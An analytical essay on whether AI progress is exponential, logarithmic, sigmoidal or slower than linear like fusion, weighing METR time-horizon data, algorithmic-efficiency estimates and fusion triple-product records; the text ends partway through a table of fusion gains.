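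### How fast better algorithms cut the compute needed

The other standard reply to the logarithmic view is that algorithms improve. Ord answers that this doesn't change the shape of the curve. If a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for every result by a factor of three, the next improvement still requires multiplying compute by as much as before. Experiments with optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, support this. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* compares the standard optimizer with four newer ones and finds that the newer ones reach a given loss with less compute, but that the exponent relating loss to compute is nearly the same at large scale.

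However, a saving that recurs every year raises effective compute just as a growing budget does, so its rate matters. Estimates of that rate vary widely. Most of the estimates below come from Tadepalli's (2026) compilation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and the fourth comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| Performance held fixed | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
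|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Accuracy at classifying images | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 |
| Score on graduate-level science questions (inference compute) | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
| Combined benchmark score, best algorithms at each date | 9 times | 3–40 |
| Language-model loss, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | – |

The low figure in the last row is based on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured the compute each version needed. Most innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and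 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a reduction of about 77 times.

The Transformer therefore improved the exponent as well as the constant, which is an exception to Ord's rule. The savings from this one invention keep growing as developers scale up, which looks like new algorithmic progress each year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they can explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, both of which depend on scale. The remaining explained gains amount to a factor of about 2.6 over 11 years.

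If this is right, algorithmic progress would offset less of a spending slowdown than the usual estimate of threefold a year implies, because much of the measured gain would disappear if compute stopped growing. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the result depends on a long extrapolation. They also covered only pre-training, so they leave out the more recent gains from RL.

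Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon, with a range of 31% to 71%, and that training compute accounts for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the time horizon in hours would still grow exponentially, but its doubling time would lengthen from the 131 days METR estimated in January to about nine and a half months.

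### Whether longer time horizons come from costlier runs

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that a longer time horizon might also mean only that developers let their models run for longer. It cites a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the top-scoring model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt, while Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27 and scored notably lower. If running a model for longer improves its answers, an exponential rise in the horizon could reflect an exponential rise in running time.

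Ord tries to measure this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Over the seven years of METR's series, the number of tokens models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Some of that growth is unavoidable, since longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Ord therefore divides the cost of a task by the time a human would need, which gives an hourly rate for the AI.

METR published a chart showing how each model's time horizon rises with the budget per task. At their most economical points, Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limit of the models' abilities, the cost rose to about $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord concluded that rising spending explained part of METR's trend. Ord called the evidence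 moderate and noted that the chart covered few models and that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

The calculation has a more serious problem. The budget in METR's chart is the most a model may spend on any one task, so it has to cover the longest tasks the model solves, which can be much longer than its 50% horizon. Ord's method may divide the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of an hour and a half, which would make the hourly rate too high.

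METR's public data also include the number of tokens in each run, which allows a more direct estimate of cost. At list prices, successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share shows no upward trend from older models to newer ones. When only runs costing less than 1/32 of the human price count as successes, the horizon has still doubled about every three months since 2024, much as it has with no cost limit. Successful runs are probably cheaper than average for tasks of their length, so 3% may underestimate the typical cost. This bias could hide a rising trend only if it became stronger with each new model.

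The essay and Ord are therefore right that the frontier models use far more compute per task than their predecessors did. On present evidence, most of the increase is proportional to the length of the work, and METR's trend would look much the same if developers had been frugal. If a run does cost too much, the wait may be short. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four or more each year, so a task that costs ten times too much today would be affordable within about 20 months.

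## The view that AI capability follows a sigmoid and will level off soon

People who expect AI to follow an S-curve usually accept that it has improved fast. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* finds the S-curve mainly in benchmark scores, which have to flatten near 100% even if AI keeps improving. A February 2026 paper by Ge, Bastani and Bastani is harder to dismiss because it looks for the curve in METR's time horizons, which have no built-in maximum. It concludes that the inflection point has already passed.

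### A single sigmoid

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This means the logistic curve typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

These errors don't show which curve is better, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise the error in minutes, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives GPT-4 twice the 5.4 minutes that METR originally measured, the error in minutes is about the same as missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 4%. On a logarithmic scale, the squared error for GPT-4 is about 300 times larger. A curve that minimises the error in minutes therefore follows the newest few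 models closely and is barely affected by the first five years of the series.

Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair. They also point out that their models have more parameters than METR's and that they measured every error on the data they used for fitting.

The logarithm is probably the better choice, because the uncertainty in METR's estimates grows with the horizon. In the older task suite, METR gave ranges of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, both about a factor of two either way. A curve that passes within 5 minutes of most points is partly fitting noise.

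*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis from early 2026, offers a fairer test by judging four possible paths for the models' underlying ability by the same measure. One is a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon. Two others can curve upwards, and the last levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The straight line reached a one-month horizon around September 2028, while the path with a ceiling almost never reached it.

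The data available in early 2026 did not rule out a ceiling, but they gave little support to the claim that growth had already slowed. One of the four paths could bend either way, and the data favoured growth faster than exponential.

### The ceiling that the fitted curve implies

OpenAI released o3 shortly before the inflection point of 6 June 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 shortly after. At the time, METR estimated their time horizons at 94 and 109 minutes. The fitted curve must have passed close to 100 minutes at the inflection point, so its ceiling, which is twice as high, was about 200 minutes.

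METR had already published a higher figure on 19 December 2025, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 289 minutes. The 15 models almost certainly did not include Opus 4.5, because missing its horizon by nearly 90 minutes would alone have raised the mean squared error above 500.

The dates in the table are when METR published each result. The corrected figures for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the last row uses the working week that Faisal reports.

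| Model | Published | 50% horizon in hours | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 | at least 4.8 |
| Leading models, including GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 | about 12 |

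Only the first row uses the same tasks as the fit. The January suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at just over five hours, almost exactly the lower end of Cotra's range for Opus 4.6, so in February a defender of the curve could still have blamed noise. By November the best models' horizons were about eight times even the raised ceiling. No plausible measurement error is that large, so the single sigmoid was wrong about when growth would slow.

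*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, ranked the paper first in a mock hall of fame for trends that people wrongly expected to flatten. The post objects that, although every exponential has to end at some point, an analyst needs a reason to think it is ending at the time of the analysis.

The mockery is a little unfair to the paper, because its authors wrote that they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they offered a plateau as a plausible alternative to be tested against later data. Their conclusion describes growth as plateauing "or possibly linear". But they still made a forecast by giving a date for the inflection point, because a logistic curve can at most double after that date.

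The paper's original title was a question about whether AI capabilities were increasing exponentially. The later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract keeps the claim that the inflection point has already passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. Ge and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism or a new fit that includes 2026 models.

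### Base models multiplied by reasoning

The paper's other model is more interesting, because it gives a reason for the shape. Ge and colleagues split a model's time horizon into two factors and multiply them:

h = b × r

Here b is the capability of the base model, which comes from training on text, and r is the contribution of the later training that teaches it to reason. Each factor follows its own sigmoid over time. On this account, the early growth came from scaling up base models. When that growth began to level off, reasoning training started a second period of growth, which the authors describe as a steep linear rise from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

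They estimated the curves from METR's records of individual runs, choosing the parameters that made the observed successes and failures most likely. They also tried exponentials and flexible splines, but the sigmoids came closest to the measured horizons. The inflection point for base models fell on 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning fell on 6 June 2026, about four months after the paper came out.

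Epoch AI provides some independent support for the idea that reasoning was a separate wave, attributing the acceleration it found on three of its four measures to reasoning models. How the two factors combine is less certain. Ge and colleagues say that their analysis assumes the factors multiply, and that others would need to do substantial work to validate this. The factors are also hard to tell apart because most leading models since late 2024 are reasoning models, so their horizons show only the product. If base models had kept improving at the old rate, the fit could have credited those gains to reasoning.

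The two-factor model gave nearly the same values as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattened. With a seven-month doubling time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025 grows to 4.7 hours by that date, and GPT-5's 138 minutes in August 2025 grows to 6.7 hours. By July both factors were past their inflection points, so each was above half its ceiling and their product was above a quarter of its ceiling. The product's ceiling could therefore be at most about 27 hours. If base models were nearly exhausted by then, as the account suggests, it would be between 9 and 14 hours.

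The best models were well above even the higher limit by November. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is only approximate, but the two-factor model's ceiling also seems to have been too low.

Its date for the inflection point is harder to dismiss. At an inflection point, the number of hours gained per month stops rising. The horizon grew by 7 hours in the two and a half months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, or about 2.8 hours a month, and by about 28 hours in the nine and a half months from Opus 4.6 to late November, or 2.9 hours a month. Read literally, these figures show linear growth since late 2025, as a sigmoid does around its midpoint.

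But this depends heavily on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. If its true horizon was 8 hours, which is well within the estimate's range, the monthly gain rose from 1.2 to 3.4 hours. The continued doubling in METR's November update is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one uncertain point from the old suite.

### Why a product of sigmoids can look exponential

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens with more than two components. Suppose capability is the product of k sigmoids whose inflection points come at equal intervals α:

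f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's fit, so every component rises from near 0 towards 1. When the interval α is at least 2, the theorem puts these limits on f:

| Period | f is at least | f is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Before the components start to run out (x ≤ 0) | (1/5) · e^(kx − αk(k+1)/2) | e^(kx − αk(k+1)/2) |
| Between the inflection points of components j and j + 1 | (1/20) · e^(−α(k−j)(k−j+1)/2) | e^(−α(k−j)(k−j−1)/2) |
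| After the last inflection point (x ≥ kα) | 1/4 | 1 |

In the top row, both limits grow as e^(kx), so capability rises exponentially even though every component has a ceiling. In the bottom row, capability can grow at most fourfold more. An observer who had seen only the early period would see a clean exponential and no sign of the plateau.

The middle row describes a gradual slowdown. Each sigmoid grows exponentially until it nears its inflection point and then nearly stops, so the growth rate of the product is roughly proportional to the number of components still growing. With four components, the rate falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, and the doubling time lengthens to 1.33, 2 and then 4 times its original value before growth ends. With 20 components, losing the first one lengthens the doubling time by only about 5%, and the curve would look exponential for much longer.

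The theorem does not fit AI progress easily. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve always falls, so the growth rate of a product of logistic curves must fall too. But the growth rate in METR's series rose around 2024, when its doubling time got shorter. The formula also assumes that all k components grow from the beginning, including those that represent technologies nobody has invented yet.

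A small change removes both problems. Each new technology now multiplies capability by 1 until someone invents it, and then its factor rises along a sigmoid to some higher level. Capability growth can therefore speed up when a strong new technology arrives. If a technology that eventually multiplied the time horizon by 8 were invented every year, the horizon would double every four months on average for as long as the inventions continued.

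With this change, however, the mathematics no longer predicts a plateau. Even in the original theorem, the plateau follows from assuming that k is finite and that the last component is already in the product. We can't determine k from METR's data, because technologies that don't exist yet haven't affected past results. Ge and colleagues accept this, and they leave open whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which they write is a question for people who know the field.

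### Whether growth needs a new breakthrough each time

The failure of predicted dates for a plateau does not refute the claim that any one technique eventually stops producing gains, and that exponential growth therefore needs a supply of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that just two advances account for most of the explained gains in training efficiency gives this claim some support. If progress comes in a few large steps like these, a long gap between steps would look like a plateau, whereas if it comes from hundreds of small improvements, the failure of any one would hardly matter. Ge and colleagues say that their two factors could be split further, into data, architecture and several kinds of training, but that there is too little public information to do so.

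One reason to expect gains from reasoning models to slow is that developers can raise reinforcement learning from a tiny share of compute to a large one only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, put growth in time horizons at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Such a slowdown would make one component of AI progress sigmoidal, but it would not imply a ceiling for AI as a whole. It had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months was still equivalent to growth of 10 times a year.

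Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model the causes of progress, such as the growth of data centres and the rate of algorithmic improvement, or admit ignorance and use a default rule. It suggests Lindy's Law, under which a process one knows nothing about will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, if a trend has run for t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s/(t + s). Counting from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old, so the chance of its ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%.

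The demand for an explanation is fair, and neither fitted sigmoid meets it, because neither includes a reason for its ceiling to be where it is. But the post's default rule supports the exponential view less than it seems to, because it counts from the last time the trend changed shape. That was arguably in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. By December 2026 the current trend was about two years old, so the same formula gives a 50% chance that it changes within another two years. That change could also be another acceleration, as the last one was.

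Gains from reasoning may also level off sooner in some kinds of work than in others. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, which is easy in coding and mathematics and hard in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that, for one of the judgement tasks in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

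Naam finds a similar gap in OpenAI's data on its own internal work. Extrapolating METR's measure gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. This gap doesn't show that progress is levelling off, since a factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or two years at the November pace. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. That is more relevant, but four months is too short to establish a plateau, and the 26.7 hours is itself an estimate from ECI scores. If the internal figure keeps growing slowly through 2027 while METR's continues to double every few months, it would be reasonable to conclude that the reasoning wave is levelling off for everyday research work but continuing for tasks that a program can check.

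## The view that AI, like fusion and quantum computing, progresses slower than linearly

Some sceptics doubt that AI is getting much closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They compare AI with nuclear fusion, which would generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, and sometimes with quantum computing, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems that ordinary computers can't. All three could be very valuable, and people in each field have promised results much sooner than they could deliver them.

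### Who makes the comparison

Most published comparisons cover only two of the three fields. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) applies the joke that fusion is "always 20 years away" to AGI. Shiny Croak's *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* (2025) also compares fusion with AI, on the grounds that both projects began in the 1950s with hopes of quick success and that early experiments showed how hard the problems were. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Will Quantum Computing Turn Out Just Like Nuclear Fusion?* compares only quantum computing and fusion, and concludes that quantum computing will not turn out the same way, partly because anyone can already run a program on a small quantum computer over the internet.

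Writers who discuss AI, fusion and quantum computing together are often optimistic about AI. Clark (2024), in *Holy Trinity of AI, Fusion and Quantum computing could create new future*, expects the three to transform productivity together in the 2030s and 2040s. Datta, in *The world that awaits us*, lists AI with fusion, quantum computing and fuel cells, but singles out AI as "already transformative technology". Willems (2025), in *Beyond the Plateau*, expects a slowdown and names fusion and quantum computing as breakthroughs that may not come. The sceptical comparison seems more common in conversation than in print.

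The forum post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* argues that AGI would probably take longer than fusion because it lacked three of fusion's advantages. Physicists fully understand the laws that govern fusion, they have a blueprint they expect to work, and governments have committed tens of billions of dollars to building it. The funding comparison is out of date, because the post put the largest AI projects at tens of millions of dollars.

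There is still no theory, but its absence doesn't show that AGI is far away. One reply to the post points out that people can judge how hard fusion is because the physics is known. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AGI, so it could come much later than expected or much sooner. Another reply mentions Hitler's planned railway between European cities, with tracks three metres wide, which nobody built even though it needed no dramatic new technology.

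### What "slower than linear" can mean

People who call a technology slower than linear may mean that its expected arrival date keeps moving back, that each step takes more effort than the last, or that it produces nothing useful for decades. A technology can have any of these problems without the others.

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, draws on 60 years in plasma physics to describe how the expected date of a fusion reactor has receded. When the fusion programmes were 10 years old, a reactor was expected to be 10 years away. When they were 20 years old, it was 20 years away, and by 2022 a commercial reactor could be more than 50 years away. This is worse than the joke that fusion is always 30 years away, which would move the expected date back by one year each year. On Turchi's account, it moves back by two. For a programme that began in 1955, the expected date would have been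 1975 after 10 years and 2015 after 30.

Lindy's Law gives the same dates using only the programme's age, so the briefings Turchi heard seem to have contained little other information about when fusion would arrive. Turchi suspects that optimism drives forecasts until a technology has left its exploratory stage.

Quantum computing had a similar record. According to the US National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019), the consultancy Gartner listed it as an emerging technology 11 times between 2000 and 2017, and each time expected commercial use to be more than 10 years away.

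However, forecast dates can keep receding while the technology improves at a steady or even rising rate, because people may keep discovering that the goal is further away than they thought.

The growing effort that each improvement takes bears more directly on the rate of progress. If researchers make the easy improvements first and their budget stays the same, each year adds less than the one before. But improvements also got harder in computer chips, the best-known case of exponential growth, and the industry kept up the pace by spending more on research. By the National Academies' figures, the computer hardware industry's revenue grew more than a thousandfold over about 50 years, and the share it spent on research stayed roughly constant. Research spending therefore doubled about ten times, while the cost of a transistor halved about 25 times.

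### How exponential improvement can look like no progress

Some technologies have almost no practical value until they pass a threshold. A fusion plant that uses more electricity than it generates has none to sell, even if it is much better than earlier plants.

Suppose a device starts with a score of 1, doubles its score every year and needs a score of 1,000,000 to be useful. The last column shows how many more years it would need to reach 1,000,000 if every future year added as many points as the most recent year did.

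| Year | Score | Share of the requirement | Useful output | Years left at last year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% | None | 62,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | None | 1,951 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% | None | 59 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 52% | None | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105% | Full | 0 |

After ten years, half the time needed, the device has reached only a thousandth of the required score. An investor who looks at sales sees none for almost 20 years and then a sudden breakthrough, although the rate of improvement never changed.

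The threshold can also rise. If a rival technology improves and the threshold doubles every two years, the device needs about 40 years to reach it instead of 20. If researchers discover about every three years that the threshold is ten times higher than they thought, the device never gets closer and the expected date keeps receding, even though the device's performance still doubles every year.

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* describes how superconducting supercomputer components lost to this kind of competition. The components worked but needed liquid helium cooling, and buyers chose cheaper alternatives with similar performance. Quantum computers face the same problem because they have to outperform ordinary computers, which are also improving.

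The threshold for useful quantum computing looked very distant when the National Academies' committee assessed the field in mid-2018. Large-scale error correction would require error rates 10 to 100 times lower than those of the larger machines of the time. Even then, a useful machine would need at least 100,000 times as many physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) as those machines had, or about 17 doublings. The committee warned that even if research progressed steadily, the first commercially useful application might need far more qubits than anyone expected to have soon.

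No fusion company has sold power from a plant yet. One, Helion Energy, plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

The threshold argument gives a good reason not to infer that a field has stood still just because it has gone decades without a product. But it isn't evidence that the field is improving exponentially, because a device stuck at a score of 10 would have no sales either. Only laboratory measurements can distinguish a stalled field from one that is improving exponentially.

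### Missed dates and AI winters

AI's history is the best evidence for the comparison. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Another founder, Marvin Minsky, thought in 1970 that such machines were a few years away. Hong (2026), in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, compares Minsky's forecast with today's promises of an "Intelligence Age", which is also supposed to be a few years away.

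Disappointment twice led to an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapsed. Stanford University dates the first to 1974–80, after the enthusiasm of the 1950s and 1960s. Interest revived in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists. These also fell short of expectations, and a second winter lasted from the late 1980s into the 1990s.

Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, took even longer to become useful. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks traces them from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 to a standard design in 1960. They didn't displace other methods of labelling images until 2012, and large language models arrived a decade after that. Brooks counts sixty years of research, during which people declared the approach dead many times. An observer in 1995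 could reasonably have grouped neural networks with fusion.

Some more recent AI forecasts were also too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and said that hospitals should stop training them. Nine years later, AI had not replaced them. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within six months, which was also wrong.

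But experts have also underestimated AI progress. Hinton has since said he is astonished at how quickly AI has progressed. Amodei's forecast was wrong but much closer than those of the 1960s, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies by late 2026.

In *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals* (Gelman, 2018), Mark Palko, who started the list, includes fusion and AI among goals that proved much harder than people expected around 1970. After the rapid advances of the postwar years, people extrapolated from one success to the next. It had taken about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor small enough for a submarine, so a fusion reactor didn't seem far off. Palko thinks the run of success made people believe they were at the start or middle of a long rise when they were near its end, an explanation that may also apply today.

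This is a fair warning to anyone who extends METR's chart for another decade, but a list of disappointments can't show how often a successful run ends in disappointment. A reader of Gelman's blog replied that for every goal that took longer than expected, another had arrived much faster, mostly in computing.

Neural networks also show that a long period without results can end. Turchi gives another example, electric rocket propulsion, which people used to joke was 30 years away. Hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Turchi attributes this success to frequent rounds of building and testing, which the size and cost of fusion experiments may not allow. AI is more like electric propulsion than fusion, because developers release new models every few months and soon learn what works.

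### Revenue that pays for the next step

The strongest argument against the comparison is that AI already earns money, long before reaching its final goal. Suppose some customers would pay for the imaginary device when it scored 10, and more when it scored 100 or 1,000. It would go on sale in year 4 and bring in revenue for 16 years before reaching 1,000,000. AI is much more like this. OpenAI could sell access to GPT-4 even though the model had a time horizon of only about four minutes.

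The National Academies call this a "virtuous cycle" and use it to explain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Better manufacturing made chips cheaper, so companies sold more of them and could pay for the next, harder improvement. Without such a cycle, a promising technology can fail. From the 1970s several groups tried to build computer chips from gallium arsenide, which makes faster transistors than silicon. They needed better manufacturing to compete with silicon, but they needed sales to pay for it. General-purpose gallium arsenide chips never became competitive.

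Quantum computing was in a similar position. In *Next Steps in Quantum Computing*, Martonosi and Roetteler (2018) saw "no positive prognosis for a virtuous cycle" and warned that progress might stall without a useful application within ten years. The National Academies' 2019 assessment was slightly more hopeful. It found that the cycle had not begun, but said that a major breakthrough or a near-term commercial application could start it. At the time, nobody knew of an application for machines with a few hundred uncorrected qubits. The Computing Community Consortium's *5 Year Update to the Next Steps in Quantum Computing* (2024) reported that researchers had significantly narrowed the gap between useful algorithms and the available hardware, but still had much to do, especially on errors.

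Private investment alone doesn't start the cycle. AI Impacts' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI* once described a fusion start-up as similar in scale to the leading AI company. OpenAI has since grown far larger, and one obvious reason is that it had products to sell.

AI's cycle is less secure than the one behind Moore's law because it also depends on investors. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI progress might not be linear* warns that investors may pull back if steady gains keep requiring more expensive computing power and large profits don't follow. The second AI winter is a reason to take this seriously, since companies were already buying expert systems when it began. A loss of funding would slow AI, but developers would still have products to sell, unlike fusion companies and most early AI laboratories.

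### How much of the comparison fits AI in 2026

Each further step in AI takes much more computing power than the last, as the logarithmic view holds. But progress per year has not slowed, because developers have increased their spending fast enough to compensate, as chipmakers did.

The claim that AI produces nothing useful for decades no longer holds. Brooks defends a weaker version, in which the delay comes between invention and widespread use. He argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway in 1987, and in 2026 the market leader, Waymo, had a licence for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Individuals have taken up chatbots much faster, but Brooks's argument is mainly about businesses that have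 to reorganise their work, and it may well hold for them. Slow adoption would delay AI's effect on the economy, but it wouldn't slow the improvement of the models.

Whether the predicted arrival date is still getting later depends on the goal. On the software tasks that METR measures, forecasters have recently been more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it. AGI is different because it is a single distant threshold, like a working fusion plant. Nobody has agreed what score an AI would need to reach it, so we can't calculate how many doublings are left, even with an accurate growth rate.

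## How fast fusion has progressed

Unlike AGI, fusion has an agreed target. Physicists have known since the 1950s roughly what conditions a fusion plant has to reach, so they can calculate how far each experiment falls short. On their standard measure, the leading type of machine improved exponentially from 1969 to 1995, slightly faster than computer chips, but has not set a record since.

### What a fusion plasma has to achieve

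Most experiments aim to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes with 80% of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which can stay behind and heat the rest of the fuel. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from the nuclei.

In 1955 J. D. Lawson worked out what a useful fusion system would need. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) derive the modern form of these requirements, the Lawson criteria, in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The plasma has to be hotter than 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 50 million °C, because below that it radiates away more energy than the helium produced by fusion supplies, however dense it is. Its density multiplied by its confinement time, the time in which it leaks as much heat as it contains, also has to be high enough, so a thinner plasma has to hold its heat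 for longer.

Multiplying density, temperature and confinement time gives the triple product. The international reactor ITER, for example, should reach 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, 20 keV and 3.7 seconds, or 7.4 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. For a uniform, pure plasma, the triple product needed is

nTτ = 3T² / [(f + 1/Q)·R·E/4 − B·√T]

where n is density, T temperature, τ confinement time and Q the gain, meaning fusion energy divided by the heating energy the fuel absorbs. E is the energy of one reaction, f the share of it that the helium carries (about 0.2), and R measures how readily nuclei fuse at temperature T. The last term is the energy lost as radiation. At ignition the helium alone keeps the plasma hot, so Q is infinite and 1/Q disappears.

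A gain of 1 requires a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰, at a temperature of 14 keV, and ignition requires 2.9 × 10²¹. Wurzel and Hsu think a magnetic power plant would need a gain of about 20, which requires 2.3 × 10²¹. Real plasmas contain impurities and are cooler and thinner near the edge, so a power plant needs roughly double that, or about 5 × 10²¹.

### Twenty-six years of exponential growth

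The best results have come from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields. The table gives some of the records in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025).

| Year | Tokamak | Temperature in keV | Triple product in keV·s/m³ | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | – |
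| 1974 | TFR | 0.95 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 years |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 years |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET | 18.6 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 9 years |

The fusion triple product doubled about 15 times in the 26 years from T-3 to TFTR, or once every 1.7 years. The cost of a transistor halved about every two years under Moore's law, according to the National Academies' figures.

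The triple product is an incomplete measure of progress towards a power plant, because the plasma must also be hot enough. The records of 1978 and 1984 came from dense plasmas far below 4.3 keV, which could never have ignited at that temperature. The next step, to JET in 1991, was a bigger advance than its fivefold increase suggests, because it also brought the plasma to a temperature at which a reactor could work. Progress towards a power plant was therefore probably more even than the doubling times imply.

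TFTR's record plasma was hotter than it needed to be, and its gain was only 0.16. In 1997 JET reached a gain of 0.63 with a triple product about 40% lower than TFTR's. Wurzel and Hsu therefore warn readers to check the plasma temperature when they see a triple-product claim.

No tokamak has beaten TFTR's triple product since. JET managed 2.2 × 10²⁰ in 2021, less than a third of the record. A run in September 2016 reached about a tenth of TFTR's triple product, though Graziano (2026), in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, celebrates it for pushing a tokamak "farther than any had ever been pushed".

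Newer approaches are improving from much lower starting points. Zap Energy's FuZE, which squeezes plasma with an electric current, improved from 2.2 × 10¹⁷ in 2018 to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, doubling about every 1.6 years. Tokamaks improved that fast in their best decades, but FuZE had only reached their 1974 level by 2022. The estimate also assumes a confinement time that nobody has measured directly. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that General Fusion announced a "world first" in October 2026 because its machine had heated plasma past 1 keV. A tokamak had reached 1.5 keV by 1976. A result like this can be real progress for one design without bringing the whole field closer to a power plant.

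### Gain, and why a gain above 1 is not net electricity

Progress looks quite different at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its beams heat the inside of a small metal can, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a fuel capsule and make the rest implode. The compressed fuel then burns for less than a billionth of a second. The table lists scientific gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the plasma or, at NIF, to the target.

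| Date | Machine | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | JET | 0.12 |
| May 1994 | TFTR | 0.28 |
| October 1997 | JET | 0.63 |
| September 2013 | NIF | 0.01 |
| February 2021 | NIF | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | NIF | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | NIF | 1.5 |
| October 2023 | JET | 0.37 |
| February 2024 | NIF | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | NIF | 4.13 |

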